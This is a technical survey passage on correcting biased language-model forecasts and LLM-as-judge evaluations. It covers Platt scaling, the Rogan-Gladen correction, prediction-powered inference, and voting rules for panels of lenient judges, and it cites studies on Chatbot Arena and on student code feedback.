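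However, that index exaggerates the benefit of bold forecasts. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 100% has a lower expected absolute error than a forecast of 70%. The paper's revised version bases the index on squared error, which doesn't reward this overconfidence. The revised version reports no statistically clear overall gain from calibration with the main model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, and small gains with Kimi K2.5.

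Source offsets also need a safeguard when a source has few past questions. If a source has only eight, all forecast at 0.3, and none of the events happened, the best-fitting offset is minus infinity, which would turn every later forecast from that source into 0. Murphy therefore adds the sum of the squared offsets to the total log loss as a penalty. With this penalty, the offset in the example is about −0.70, which lowers the forecast from 0.3 to 0.18. This technique, called shrinkage, pulls an estimate based on little data toward a common value.

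*When Do Language Models Add Value?* recalibrates a group's probabilities using a weighted average of the group's own slope and intercept and the global values. A group with n past outcomes gets a weight of n/(n + 50) on its own values, and the rest of the weight goes to the global ones. With 10 outcomes, the group's own values get a weight of only 17%, so a group slope of 1.8 and a global slope of 1.2 combine to 1.3. With 450 outcomes, the weight is 90%. The study applies this rule to probabilities from an outside source, with no input from a language model, as a baseline for its main method.

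### How much recalibration gains

Correction helps most with models that have not been trained for the task. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked seven models for the probability that a held-out experiment would support a biological hypothesis. Half the hypotheses were supported. The four untrained models gave probabilities that were generally too low, and each had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. The researchers fitted Platt scaling on half the cases in each of three areas of biology, applied it to the other half, and then swapped the halves.

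The correction divided the untrained models' calibration error by between 5.1 and 10.9, but that of the three trained models by only 1.3 to 3.1. Brier scores fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for the untrained models and by 0.001 to 0.007 for the trained ones. The table compares some of these results with those of Dai and colleagues, who measured calibration error slightly differently.

| Model | Trained for the task | Calibration error, before and after | Brier score, before and after | Study |
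|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | No | 0.260, 0.024 | 0.288, 0.206 | Igoe and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 0.239, 0.031 | 0.277, 0.200 | Igoe and colleagues |
| Ibis0 classifier | Yes | 0.066, 0.021 | 0.177, 0.171 | Igoe and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 0.104, 0.034 | 0.146, 0.129 | Dai and colleagues |
| OpenForecaster-8B | Yes | 0.084, 0.059 | 0.157, 0.141 | Dai and colleagues |
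| Future-as-a-label-32B | Yes | 0.046, 0.061 | 0.137, 0.138 | Dai and colleagues |

Training a model to forecast leaves less bias to correct, and the correction made Future-as-a-label-32B's forecasts slightly worse. But training doesn't always remove all the bias. The correction improved OpenForecaster-8B's Brier score almost as much as that of Claude Sonnet 4, which wasn't trained to forecast.

As with judge scores, Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change the ranking of forecasts. Researchers measure ranking by the AUC, the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't. Claude Sonnet 4's AUC was 0.723 before and after Platt scaling. Averages of human forecasts on the same questions had an AUC of 0.958. Their Brier score was 0.061, less than half of Sonnet's 0.129 after correction. In the biology study, the AUC changed by at most 0.003, and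 only because the two halves had slightly different corrections. Source offsets can reorder forecasts from different sources, but not forecasts from the same source.

*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, when asked whether Phase 3 cancer trials would be completed, answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of them. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from giving every trial the average completion rate. Platt scaling reduced DeepSeek's score to 0.148. For the 0% and 100% answers, this correction can do little more than substitute two less extreme probabilities. It can't remove the randomness in those answers. Over six runs, DeepSeek's answer switched between 0% and 100% for 21% of a subset of trials.

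### Overlap between calibration and test forecasts

A correction will look better than it is if the analyst fits and tests it on related forecasts. Murphy leaves out one forecast at a time, fits the correction to the rest and applies it to the one left out. But the 791 forecasts cover only 355 distinct questions, because a question can have several resolution dates and can appear in both benchmark rounds Murphy used. If a share price jumps the day after the forecast, "Will it be higher in a week?" and "Will it be higher in a month?" will probably both resolve to yes. When one is the test case, the other helps set the correction. Murphy warns that the estimated gains may therefore be optimistic. The risk is greater for a source's offset than for the shared slope, because far fewer independent questions determine the offset.

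Leaving out every version of a question fixes this problem, but the remaining questions can still share dates with it. The 498 questions in the AIA Forecaster's comparison all date from July 2024, so a market fall that August would have affected many of their outcomes together. A correction fitted to some of these questions could reflect the effects of that fall and so appear to work on the others.

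Splitting the data by date makes the test stricter. Dai and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to 1,917 questions that resolved between April and July 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, so the improvement for Claude Sonnet 4 held up on later questions. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026), which forecasts the Nasdaq-100 stock index, goes further by refitting the correction each week using only outcomes known by then, as someone using the forecasts in real time would have to.

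### When the questions or the model change

A correction that passes a test on later dates may still fail on a new source. Dai and colleagues applied the corrections they had fitted on Metaculus and Polymarket questions to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. Platt scaling raised the calibration error of Qwen3-32B from 0.097 to 0.148, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.141. Both also worsened its Brier score.

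Replacing the underlying model can change the bias just as much. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-4o leaned strongly toward "no" on yes-or-no questions (bias index −0.6), while the later GPT-5.4 leaned toward "yes" (+0.2). An intercept that raised GPT-4o's forecasts would therefore worsen GPT-5.4's bias. Models biased in the same direction can also differ in the size of the bias. In the cancer-trial study, where 75.4% of trials were completed, Claude's average forecast was 9.6 points too low and GPT-5.5's was 4.0 points too low.

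The new model therefore needs its own correction, but at first it has no record of forecasts with known outcomes. The Nasdaq study uses a stopgap called a prior shift, which moves a model's average log odds to match the long-run frequency of the event. The shift requires only four forecasts from the new model and none of their outcomes. However, it corrects only the model's overall tendency to forecast too high or too low, and assumes that the long-run frequency still holds.

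Testing a new model on old questions provides outcomes immediately, but the model may have learned the answers in training or may find them online. When Alur and colleagues tried OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in their system, it seemed to beat every other model. They then found that 17% of its news searches had revealed information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the benchmark. Because such leaks make forecasts look more skillful than they are, Platt scaling fitted to them would have too steep a slope and would make the model overconfident about events whose outcomes it could not look up.

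## Chatbot Arena win rates: correcting a pass-or-fail judge

A pass-or-fail verdict can't be adjusted by degrees as a score or a probability can, so the correction applies to the share of answers the judge passes, not to individual verdicts. The formula comes from disease screening. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gave a way to correct it. Lee and colleagues apply the formula to language-model judges and try it on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one.

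### From the judged share to the true share

Let θ be the share of answers that people consider correct, and p the share that the judge passes. "Positive" here means correct, so sensitivity and specificity are, as before, the shares of correct and incorrect answers that the judge labels correctly. Its passes include correct answers and incorrect ones that it should have failed:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

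Collecting the terms in θ gives a straight line:

p = J × θ + (1 − specificity), where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The slope is Youden's J, named after the statistician William Youden. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often. Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Lee and colleagues use a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 as their running example, so J is 0.6. If this judge passes 60% of a model's answers, the corrected share is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.50. If 50 of 100 answers are correct, the judge passes 45 of those and 15 of the 50 incorrect ones, which gives the same 60%.

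The same judge passes 30% of the answers from a model that is always wrong and 90% of those from a model that is always right. It overrates models with a true share below 75% and underrates those above it, because at 75% it wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails. The judge also multiplies every gap between models by J, which is 0.6 here. Models with true shares of 20% and 95% get judged shares of 42% and 87%, so a gap of 75 points shrinks to 45.

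If the judge has the same error rates for every model and J is positive, the correction keeps the models in the same order. It also doesn't make a difference between two models easier to detect, because dividing by 0.6 increases the gap and the random error by the same factor. The correction matters when someone needs to know how large the gap is or whether a model reaches a required level.

When J is low, the correction magnifies errors in the judged share. At J = 0.1, a one-point error becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share. At J = 0, the formula divides by zero. No other formula could recover the true share from the judged share, because the judged share is then the same whatever the true share is (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*).

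The correction can also give impossible values. The example judge should pass between 30% and 90% of any set of answers, so a judged share of 25% gives a corrected share of −8%. Analysts usually replace a negative share with 0. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, got impossible values in 4% of about a million simulated data sets, all by chance. In real data, an impossible value can also mean that the assumed error rates are wrong for those data. Flor and colleagues suggest that it may then be better to find out why before correcting.

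### How uncertain the corrected share is

The corrected share has two sources of uncertainty: the judge has scored a limited number of test answers, and people have labelled a limited number of calibration answers. Suppose there are n test answers, and the calibration set contains m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers. The variance of the corrected share is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

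The first term comes from the test set and the other two from the calibration set. If the example judge's judged share is 0.60, with 1,000 test answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the three terms are 0.00024, 0.000525 and 0.000225. Dividing their sum by J² = 0.36 gives a variance of 0.00275, or a standard error of 5.2 points. The 95% interval from Lee and colleagues' full method runs from about 39% to 60%. An interval that ignores the judge's errors runs from 57% to 63% and excludes the true value of 50%.

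Three quarters of the variance in this example comes from the calibration set. Judging a million answers instead of 1,000 would reduce the standard error only from 5.2 to 4.6 points.

Lee and colleagues use a version of the interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014. It adds a few imaginary cases to each count, so that a judge isn't treated as perfect just because it made no mistakes on a small calibration set. In Flor and colleagues' simulations, this interval contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time. Four older methods, including Rogan and Gladen's own, fell well short of 95%. Three of the four treat sensitivity and specificity as known exactly, which makes the intervals too narrow.

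A corrected estimate can depend heavily on a few labels, as in a medical example from the paper by Edwards and colleagues. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The researchers took the rapid test's error rates from another study, which had checked it against a laboratory test on 221 infected people and only 32 uninfected ones. One of the 32 had tested positive on the rapid test, for a specificity of 0.969. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About 80% of the variance comes from the 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate would have been 5.7% with no false positives among them and below zero with two.

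Such examples suggest choosing the mix of calibration labels deliberately. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels, which assumes that the judge is fairly accurate:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

The rule assigns more labels to the kind of answer, correct or incorrect, that the judge misgrades more often. It also assigns more to incorrect answers when the judge fails most of the test answers. The analyst first labels a pilot set, for example ten answers of each kind, to get rough error rates. For the example judge and 200 labels, the rule assigns 107 to incorrect answers and 93 to correct ones when the judge passes 60% of the test answers. This narrows the interval by only about 1% compared with an equal split. When the judge passes 36%, which corresponds to 10% actually being correct, the rule assigns 151 labels to incorrect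 answers. The interval is then 18% narrower than with an equal split if the number of test answers is very large.

However, an annotator has to label an answer to learn whether it is correct, so filling the two quotas can require extra labels. Looking for incorrect answers among those the judge failed would make the judge's specificity look too high. A simple random sample avoids both problems and is often nearly as good. In the 10% example it is better than the rule. A random sample of 200 answers would include about 180 incorrect ones, and the interval would be 24% narrower than with an equal split.

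### The Chatbot Arena experiment

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on the win rates of six models from 2023, pairing each model's answers with those of randomly chosen opponents. The true win rate was the share of pairs in which the human voter preferred the model's answer. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs. A pair is "positive" if the voter preferred the model under test, so specificity is the share of the model's losses that the judge also counted as losses.

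In each of 100 trials, the researchers randomly assigned 10% of the pairs to the calibration set and used the other 90% as the test set. The uncorrected win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The table gives the human win rates, the coverage of the 95% intervals (the share of trials in which the interval contained the true win rate) and the average width of the intervals.

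| Model | Human win rate | Coverage | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 97% | 21.0 points |
| Claude-v1 | 78.6% | 95% | 26.2 points |
| Vicuna-13B | 62.1% | 99% | 17.8 points |
| Alpaca-13B | 35.8% | 96% | 19.3 points |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 30.0% | 97% | 25.6 points |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.9% | 99% | 26.7 points |

Coverage matches or slightly exceeds the intended level, but the intervals are wide. GPT-4's win rate was 6.4 points higher than Claude-v1's, and each model's interval was more than 20 points wide. The random split also made the test easier than many real uses, because the judge's error rates on the calibration and test pairs differed only by chance. The experiment therefore could not show whether error rates measured on one set of answers hold for another.

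The researchers then measured how often each method ranked all six models correctly, using three other judges. With Gemini-3-Flash, correcting the win rates raised the share of trials with the right order from 0% to 37%. With Claude-Haiku-4.5, the share rose from 7% to 40%, but with GPT-4.1 it fell from 86% to 46%.

Applying the same correction to every model could not have changed their order, so the corrections must have differed between models. This helped with Gemini-3-Flash, because its errors favoured some models over others. GPT-4.1's uncorrected order was already mostly right, and splitting the labels into small calibration sets added noise that reversed the order of some closely ranked models. When the researchers used 40% of the pairs for calibration, correction raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 61% to 75%. The uncorrected 61% was lower than before because fewer pairs were left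 for testing.

### When the uncorrected share is closer to the truth

GPT-4.1's result illustrates the trade-off described earlier. The correction removes bias but adds variance, so it can increase the mean squared error. Greiner (2003) proposed a criterion for deciding whether to use the correction in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator in prevalence studies*. *Does It Always Help to Adjust for Misclassification of a Binary Outcome* (2005) reports the same trade-off in simulated data on farm injuries, analysed with logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to its possible causes.

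The variance formula shows when this happens for the example judge. The table assumes 1,000 test answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| True share | Average judged share | Typical error without correction | Typical error with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | 18.1 points | 6.1 points |
| 50% | 60% | 10.1 points | 5.2 points |
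| 70% | 72% | 2.5 points | 4.8 points |
| 90% | 84% | 6.1 points | 5.0 points |

At a true share of 70%, the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel and leave a bias of only 2 points, so the correction almost doubles the typical error. The correction makes the estimate worse for true shares between about 64% and 87%, and this range is wider with fewer labels. At a true share of 50%, where the judge is off by 10 points, the correction reduces the mean squared error only with at least 44 calibration labels, half of each kind.

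An analyst doesn't know the true share beforehand, so they can't look up the right row, but the corrected share and its interval give some guidance. If the uncorrected share lies well inside the interval, the data don't show a bias large enough to be worth removing. The uncorrected share still needs the wider interval, because the narrow one ignores the judge's errors and would imply more precision than the labels support.

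The correction also works for judges that use more than two labels, but it then needs a table showing, for each correct label, how often the judge gives each possible label. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible recommendations, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", and a judge that used the middle of the scale too often. With 200 calibration cases, the correction reduced the average number of papers rated "weak accept" from 312 to 265, when 250 deserved it. For "weak reject", which 300 papers deserved, the correction changed the average from 322 to 280, so the average error hardly changed, and the standard error of that average rose from 3 papers to 12. Each extra label divides the calibration cases into smaller groups, which makes the error rates less certain.

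### The corrected judge against human labels alone

Anyone who has human labels for calibration could ignore the judge and report the share of those labels that are positive. With m random labels and a true share of θ, this estimate has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m, so 200 labels and a true share of 50% give a standard error of 3.5 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise in this example. When it uses the same 200 labels to estimate the judge's error rates, its standard error is 4.6 points, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of answers.

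Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a judge must be to reverse this result. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.854, and just above that threshold the result reverses only for true shares near 50%. If both are 0.9, it reverses for true shares between 17% and 83%. Their condition is equivalent to requiring a correlation of more than 0.71 between the judge's verdicts and the human labels.

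None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though stronger ones such as Opus 4.6 came closer. The seven were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, three versions of GPT-4.1, and Gemini-3-Flash. Each pair in the test included an answer from Alpaca-13B. The comparison favored the judges because it assumed they could score unlimited pairs at no cost.

The votes are part of the difficulty because each one records a single person's preference between two answers, and people often disagree about which is better. Even a judge that always predicted the majority's preference would disagree with many individual votes, and those disagreements would count as its errors.

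Lee and colleagues also estimated GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of paired answers with human preference labels. They tried four judges, including GPT-4.1-mini, which met the condition here but not on the Arena pairs. The difference came from the task, since GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts matched the human labels more often on AlpacaEval. They conclude that the value of a corrected judge depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on the judge.

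### Using the human labels twice

The Rogan-Gladen correction loses to human labels partly because it wastes information. It uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors, although a random sample of labels also shows directly how many answers are correct. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information. It adds the average gap between people and judge on the calibration set to the judge's share on the test set:

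PPI estimate = judged test share + (human calibration share − judged calibration share)

Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers and find 47% of them correct. The judge passes 58% of the same answers, and 60% of the 1,000 in the test set. The PPI estimate is 60 + (47 − 58) = 49%. This is the offset correction applied to a share instead of a score, and it doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

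PPI still relies fully on the judge, so a poor judge can make the estimate worse than the human labels alone. PPI++ fixes this with a weight λ:

PPI++ estimate = human calibration share + λ × (judged test share − judged calibration share)

Setting λ = 0 gives the human labels alone, and λ = 1 gives PPI. The analyst chooses the λ that minimises the variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that for pass-or-fail labels the best value is

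λ = n/(n + m) × (share correct among passed answers − share correct among failed answers)

where n is the number of test answers and m the number of calibration answers. For the example judge at a true share of 50%, 75% of passed answers are correct and 12.5% of failed ones are. With 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, λ is 0.52, so the PPI++ estimate in the example above is 47 + 0.52 × (60 − 58) = 48%. If the judge's verdicts carry no information, the two shares are equal, λ is 0 and the method falls back on the human labels.

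Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, if the samples are large and the calibration answers are randomly sampled from all the answers. They also prove that with pass-or-fail labels, no standard method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. For the example judge, with 200 labels and an unlimited number of judged answers, the standard error is 2.8 points for PPI++, 3.1 for PPI, 3.5 for human labels alone and 4.6 for Rogan-Gladen. The failure of the seven judges on Chatbot Arena is therefore a result about Rogan-Gladen only, and a judge too weak to beat the human labels under that correction can still improve on them a little under PPI++.

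The differences were larger in Chen and colleagues' test on more recent Arena votes, which compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and 10% of each set of 414 to 494 votes served as calibration labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points |
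| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points |

A Rogan-Gladen interval 96 points wide covers almost every possible win rate. It is that wide because the formula divides the random error by J, which was only 0.14 to 0.46 for these judges. The uncorrected judges were not a good alternative, because in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, their intervals never contained the true win rate.

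Even PPI++ probably gained nothing from the judges here. Each calibration set had 41 to 49 votes. For samples of that size, the usual formula gives human-only intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals. In theory, PPI++ can't do worse than human labels alone when samples are large. With fewer than 50 labels and judges this weak, the small predicted gain can disappear because the analyst must also estimate λ from the same labels.

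A better judge can make a worthwhile difference. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) used PPI++ to estimate how many of the top four results in a product search were relevant. With only 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 other queries reduced it to 3.50, about as much as 18 more human-labelled queries would have. The judgments cost $946, but most were unnecessary, since 3,000 judged queries gave nearly the same standard error.

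Divekar also used the method to choose among three versions of a working search system, with 100 human labels and 8,400 judgments. The uncorrected judgments could not distinguish between the versions, but the corrected ones favoured a version that later raised daily sales by about 4% in a live trial.

### What each method assumes stays fixed

Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, PPI and PPI++ assume that the calibration answers are a random sample of the answers under evaluation, which is why their variance is lower. But people often label a calibration set once and reuse it for later models, which may be better or worse than the model that produced the calibration answers.

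Suppose that 75% of the calibration answers are correct but only 50% of the test answers are, and that the example judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. The judge passes 75% of the calibration answers because its false passes and false failures cancel, so the average gap used by PPI is zero. The judge passes 60% of the test answers, and PPI leaves this figure unchanged. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.50, the correct share.

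PPI++ does worse than PPI here because it gives the judge less weight and so relies more on human labels from a different set of answers. In the calibration set, 90% of passed answers and 30% of failed ones are correct, so with a very large test set the judge's weight, λ, is 0.6. The estimate is 75 + 0.6 × (60 − 75) = 66%. Lee and colleagues ran simulations with this judge, keeping the true test share at 50% and varying the calibration share from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen was the only method they compared that remained unbiased throughout.

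But if the judge's behaviour changes instead, Rogan-Gladen has the largest error. Suppose that 50% of both the calibration and test answers are correct, but the incorrect test answers are more persuasive, so specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The judge now passes 65% of the test answers instead of 60%. Rogan-Gladen divides the extra 5 points by 0.6, as if they came from more correct answers, so its estimate rises to 58%. PPI adds only the 5 points, and PPI++ first multiplies them by λ, which is 0.625 here. The table compares the two cases, with the true share of correct test answers at 50% in both.

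| Method | What must stay fixed | Estimate if the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 50% | Estimate if specificity fell from 0.7 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | Share of correct answers | 75% | 50% |
| PPI++ | Share correct among passed answers and among failed answers | 66% | 53% |
| PPI | Average gap between people and judge | 60% | 55% |
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 50% | 58% |

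The ranking of the methods reverses completely between the two cases, so the choice depends on where the human labels come from. If people label a random sample of the answers under evaluation, neither kind of change can occur, and PPI++ is best because it has the lowest variance. If the labels come from an older calibration set and the new model may be better or worse, Rogan-Gladen is safer, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for the new model.

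Lee and colleagues consider this reasonable when the judge and its prompt stay the same, but they acknowledge that the length or style of the answers can change the error rates. They suggest measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's result and then combining them. This helps only if the analyst has identified the feature that affects the error rates. Those rates may also depend on which model wrote the answer, and applying the same correction to every model can then distort a comparison between them.

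A few fresh labels can reveal a large change in the share of correct answers. If people label 40 random test answers, the share they mark correct has a standard error of about 8 points, which is small enough to tell a true share of 50% from the 75% in the calibration set. Forty labels are too few to check the judge's specificity, because only about 20 of the answers would be incorrect. The judge would fail about 14 of those at a specificity of 0.7 and about 12 at 0.6, and chance could easily produce that difference.

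## Feedback on faulty programs: judges that approve too readily

Developers often have human labels for a few older models and want to assess a new one without labelling its answers. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested ways to do this on 366 faulty Python programs submitted by high-school students. Fourteen language models wrote comments to help the students fix their code, and the same 14 models then judged every comment as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled all the comments from six of the models. The labels for GPT-4 came from an earlier study, and labelling the other five models' comments took about 200 hours.

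A comment was invalid if its advice was wrong or it referred to code that wasn't in the program. A writer's precision was the share of its comments that were valid.

| Writer | Comments | Invalid comments | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 911 | 123 | 86.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 873 | 40 | 95.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,230 | 88 | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1,019 | 66 | 93.5% |
| Qwen Coder Plus | 894 | 64 | 92.8% |
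| DeepSeek V2.5 | 1,046 | 72 | 93.1% |

Sensitivity is the share of valid comments that a judge accepts, and specificity is the share of invalid comments that it rejects. Most judges had a sensitivity above 96% but a specificity below 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5%, but also the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%. Overall accuracy can be high despite this leniency because invalid comments are rare. A judge that accepted every comment would agree with the human labels 92% of the time.

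Leniency also makes the models that write the feedback look more alike. A judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity has a Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.21. The gap between two models is multiplied by J, so the 8.9-point gap between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 shrinks to 1.9 points.

The judges in this study date from 2025 or earlier, but *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of model-based verifiers, finds that these verifiers still lean toward accepting. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics judge that accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

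### Why a majority vote stays lenient

Majority voting corrects a judge's mistake on a comment only if most of the panel gets that comment right. The table shows how many invalid comments a panel of three equally good judges would reject, first if their errors are independent and then if they all miss the same comments.

| Rejected by each judge | Majority, independent errors | Majority, identical errors | One objection is enough, independent errors | One objection is enough, identical errors |
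|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 70% | 97% | 70% |
| 25% | 16% | 25% | 58% | 25% |

If the judges all make the same errors, the panel is no better than one judge under either rule. If their errors are independent, a majority vote helps only when each judge rejects more than half of the invalid comments. Below that level, each judge accepts most invalid comments, so the majority accepts them even more often than a single judge does.

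In the study, a majority vote of the 14 judges had a specificity of 19.2%. Fourteen independent judges with a specificity of 25% each would have had a majority-vote specificity of only about 4%, so the real judges must largely have caught the same comments. All 14 also accepted the same 26% of the invalid comments, compared with about 2% if their errors had been independent, and no voting rule can catch those comments without rejecting everything.

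Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had labelled. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

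effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For k = 9, this gives 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would give only 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of those items may have had doubtful labels, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. Weighting the judges by their accuracy or estimated error rates closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the actual panel and an independent one.

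Asking one model several times gives even less new information. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes by Qwen3 judges correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, and mixing model families under the same prompt did not make the errors independent.

### Letting a minority reject

Jain and colleagues propose a minority veto as an alternative to majority voting. It marks a comment as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. The veto raised specificity from 19.2% to 30.9%, with a sensitivity of 95.5%.

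The researchers compared methods by maximum error, the largest gap between estimated and human-labelled precision for any of the six writers. For single judges it was 17.6 points, from an overly severe judge that estimated Qwen Coder Plus's precision at 75.2% instead of 92.8%. A majority vote had a maximum error of 14.8 points, but missing data caused much of this. About 9.7% of the verdicts were unusable, often because a judge had garbled the output format, and a comment needed eight votes to count as valid. After the researchers repaired most of the missing verdicts, the maximum error fell to 4.8 points for the majority vote and from 4.4 to 2.8 points for the veto.

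The veto still misses 69% of invalid comments. Its error is small because five of the six writers have a precision close to 94%, where the number of valid comments the veto wrongly rejects nearly equals the number of invalid ones it wrongly accepts. With the same error rates, the veto would give an estimate of 88% for a writer whose true precision is 70%. The threshold of four votes also came from the human labels, so a different task would need new labels.

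### Estimating writers and judges together

The researchers then modelled the leniency directly with a regression. They took the equation behind the Rogan-Gladen correction, which relates the share of comments a judge accepts to the writer's precision and the judge's error rates, and fitted it jointly to the known shares for all 196 pairs of 14 writers and 14 judges. The regression estimates 42 numbers, consisting of one precision for each writer and one sensitivity and one specificity for each judge.

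The accepted shares alone can't determine the writers' precisions, even though there are far more observations than unknowns. Suppose two writers have precisions of 80% and 90%, and a judge has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%. The judge accepts 91.8% and 93.9% of their comments. It would accept the same shares if the precisions were 90% and 95% and its specificity were 46%. Every other judge's specificity can be adjusted in a similar way to keep its accepted shares the same, so adding judges doesn't reveal which precisions are correct.

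Human labels on all of one writer's comments show how many valid and invalid comments each judge accepts, which gives each judge's sensitivity and specificity. If those rates also hold for a new writer, that writer's precision is the only unknown, and each of the 14 judges provides a separate estimate of it. Labelling more writers' comments makes the rates more certain, particularly specificity, because each writer contributes few invalid comments.

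The regression chooses the 42 numbers by minimising the sum of two penalties. The first measures how far the predicted accepted shares are from the observed ones. The second measures how far the fitted values are from the human-labelled precisions and from the error rates measured on the labelled writers. The second penalty gives specificity a weight of 10, precision 2 and sensitivity 1. The researchers chose these weights by trying many combinations.

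To test the method, they used every possible set of zero to five labelled writers for calibration and estimated the precision of the rest.

| Writers used for calibration | Average maximum error on the others |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8 points |
| 1 | About the same as the best voting rule |
| 2 to 4 | Below the best voting rule |
| 5 | 1.2 points |

The 1.2 points are less than half of the veto's 2.8, but 1.2 is the average of six errors, while 2.8 is the largest of six. Calibrating on five writers leaves only one to test, so the maximum error for each choice of five is just that one writer's error, and 1.2 averages these maximums. In the data before repairs, which allow a fairer comparison, even the worst choice of four or five calibration writers gave a smaller maximum error than the best voting rule.

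The writers' similarity also made the task easier. Using no judge and simply guessing that each writer's precision equals the average of the other five gives an average error of 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that, to 1.2 points. Its advantage would be clearest for an unusual writer such as GPT-4, where the guess is off by 7 points. The 1.2 figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the same six writers had to be used both to choose the weights and to test the result.

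Labelling a sample of the new writer's own comments is a serious alternative to the regression. If the writer's precision is 93%, labelling about 290 randomly chosen comments would estimate it with an average error of 1.2 percentage points. At the annotators' pace, this would take about 12 hours, compared with roughly 200 hours to label the comments of five calibration writers. The regression therefore saves labour only if a developer already has the calibration labels or expects to assess many new models.

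### Keeping weak judges and correcting the pooled score

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, asks whether it is better to keep only the most accurate judges or to use all of them and correct the result. The judges compare two answers, and the aim is to estimate the probability that a given one is better.

Li's method weights each judge's vote by ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is the judge's accuracy on the calibration set. A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, one at 50% gets zero, and one at 30% gets −0.85, which reverses its vote. In principle, the 30% judge is therefore as useful as the 70% judge. The method adds the weighted votes to get a pooled probability, then corrects it by beta calibration, a method related to Platt scaling that can adjust high and low probabilities by different amounts.

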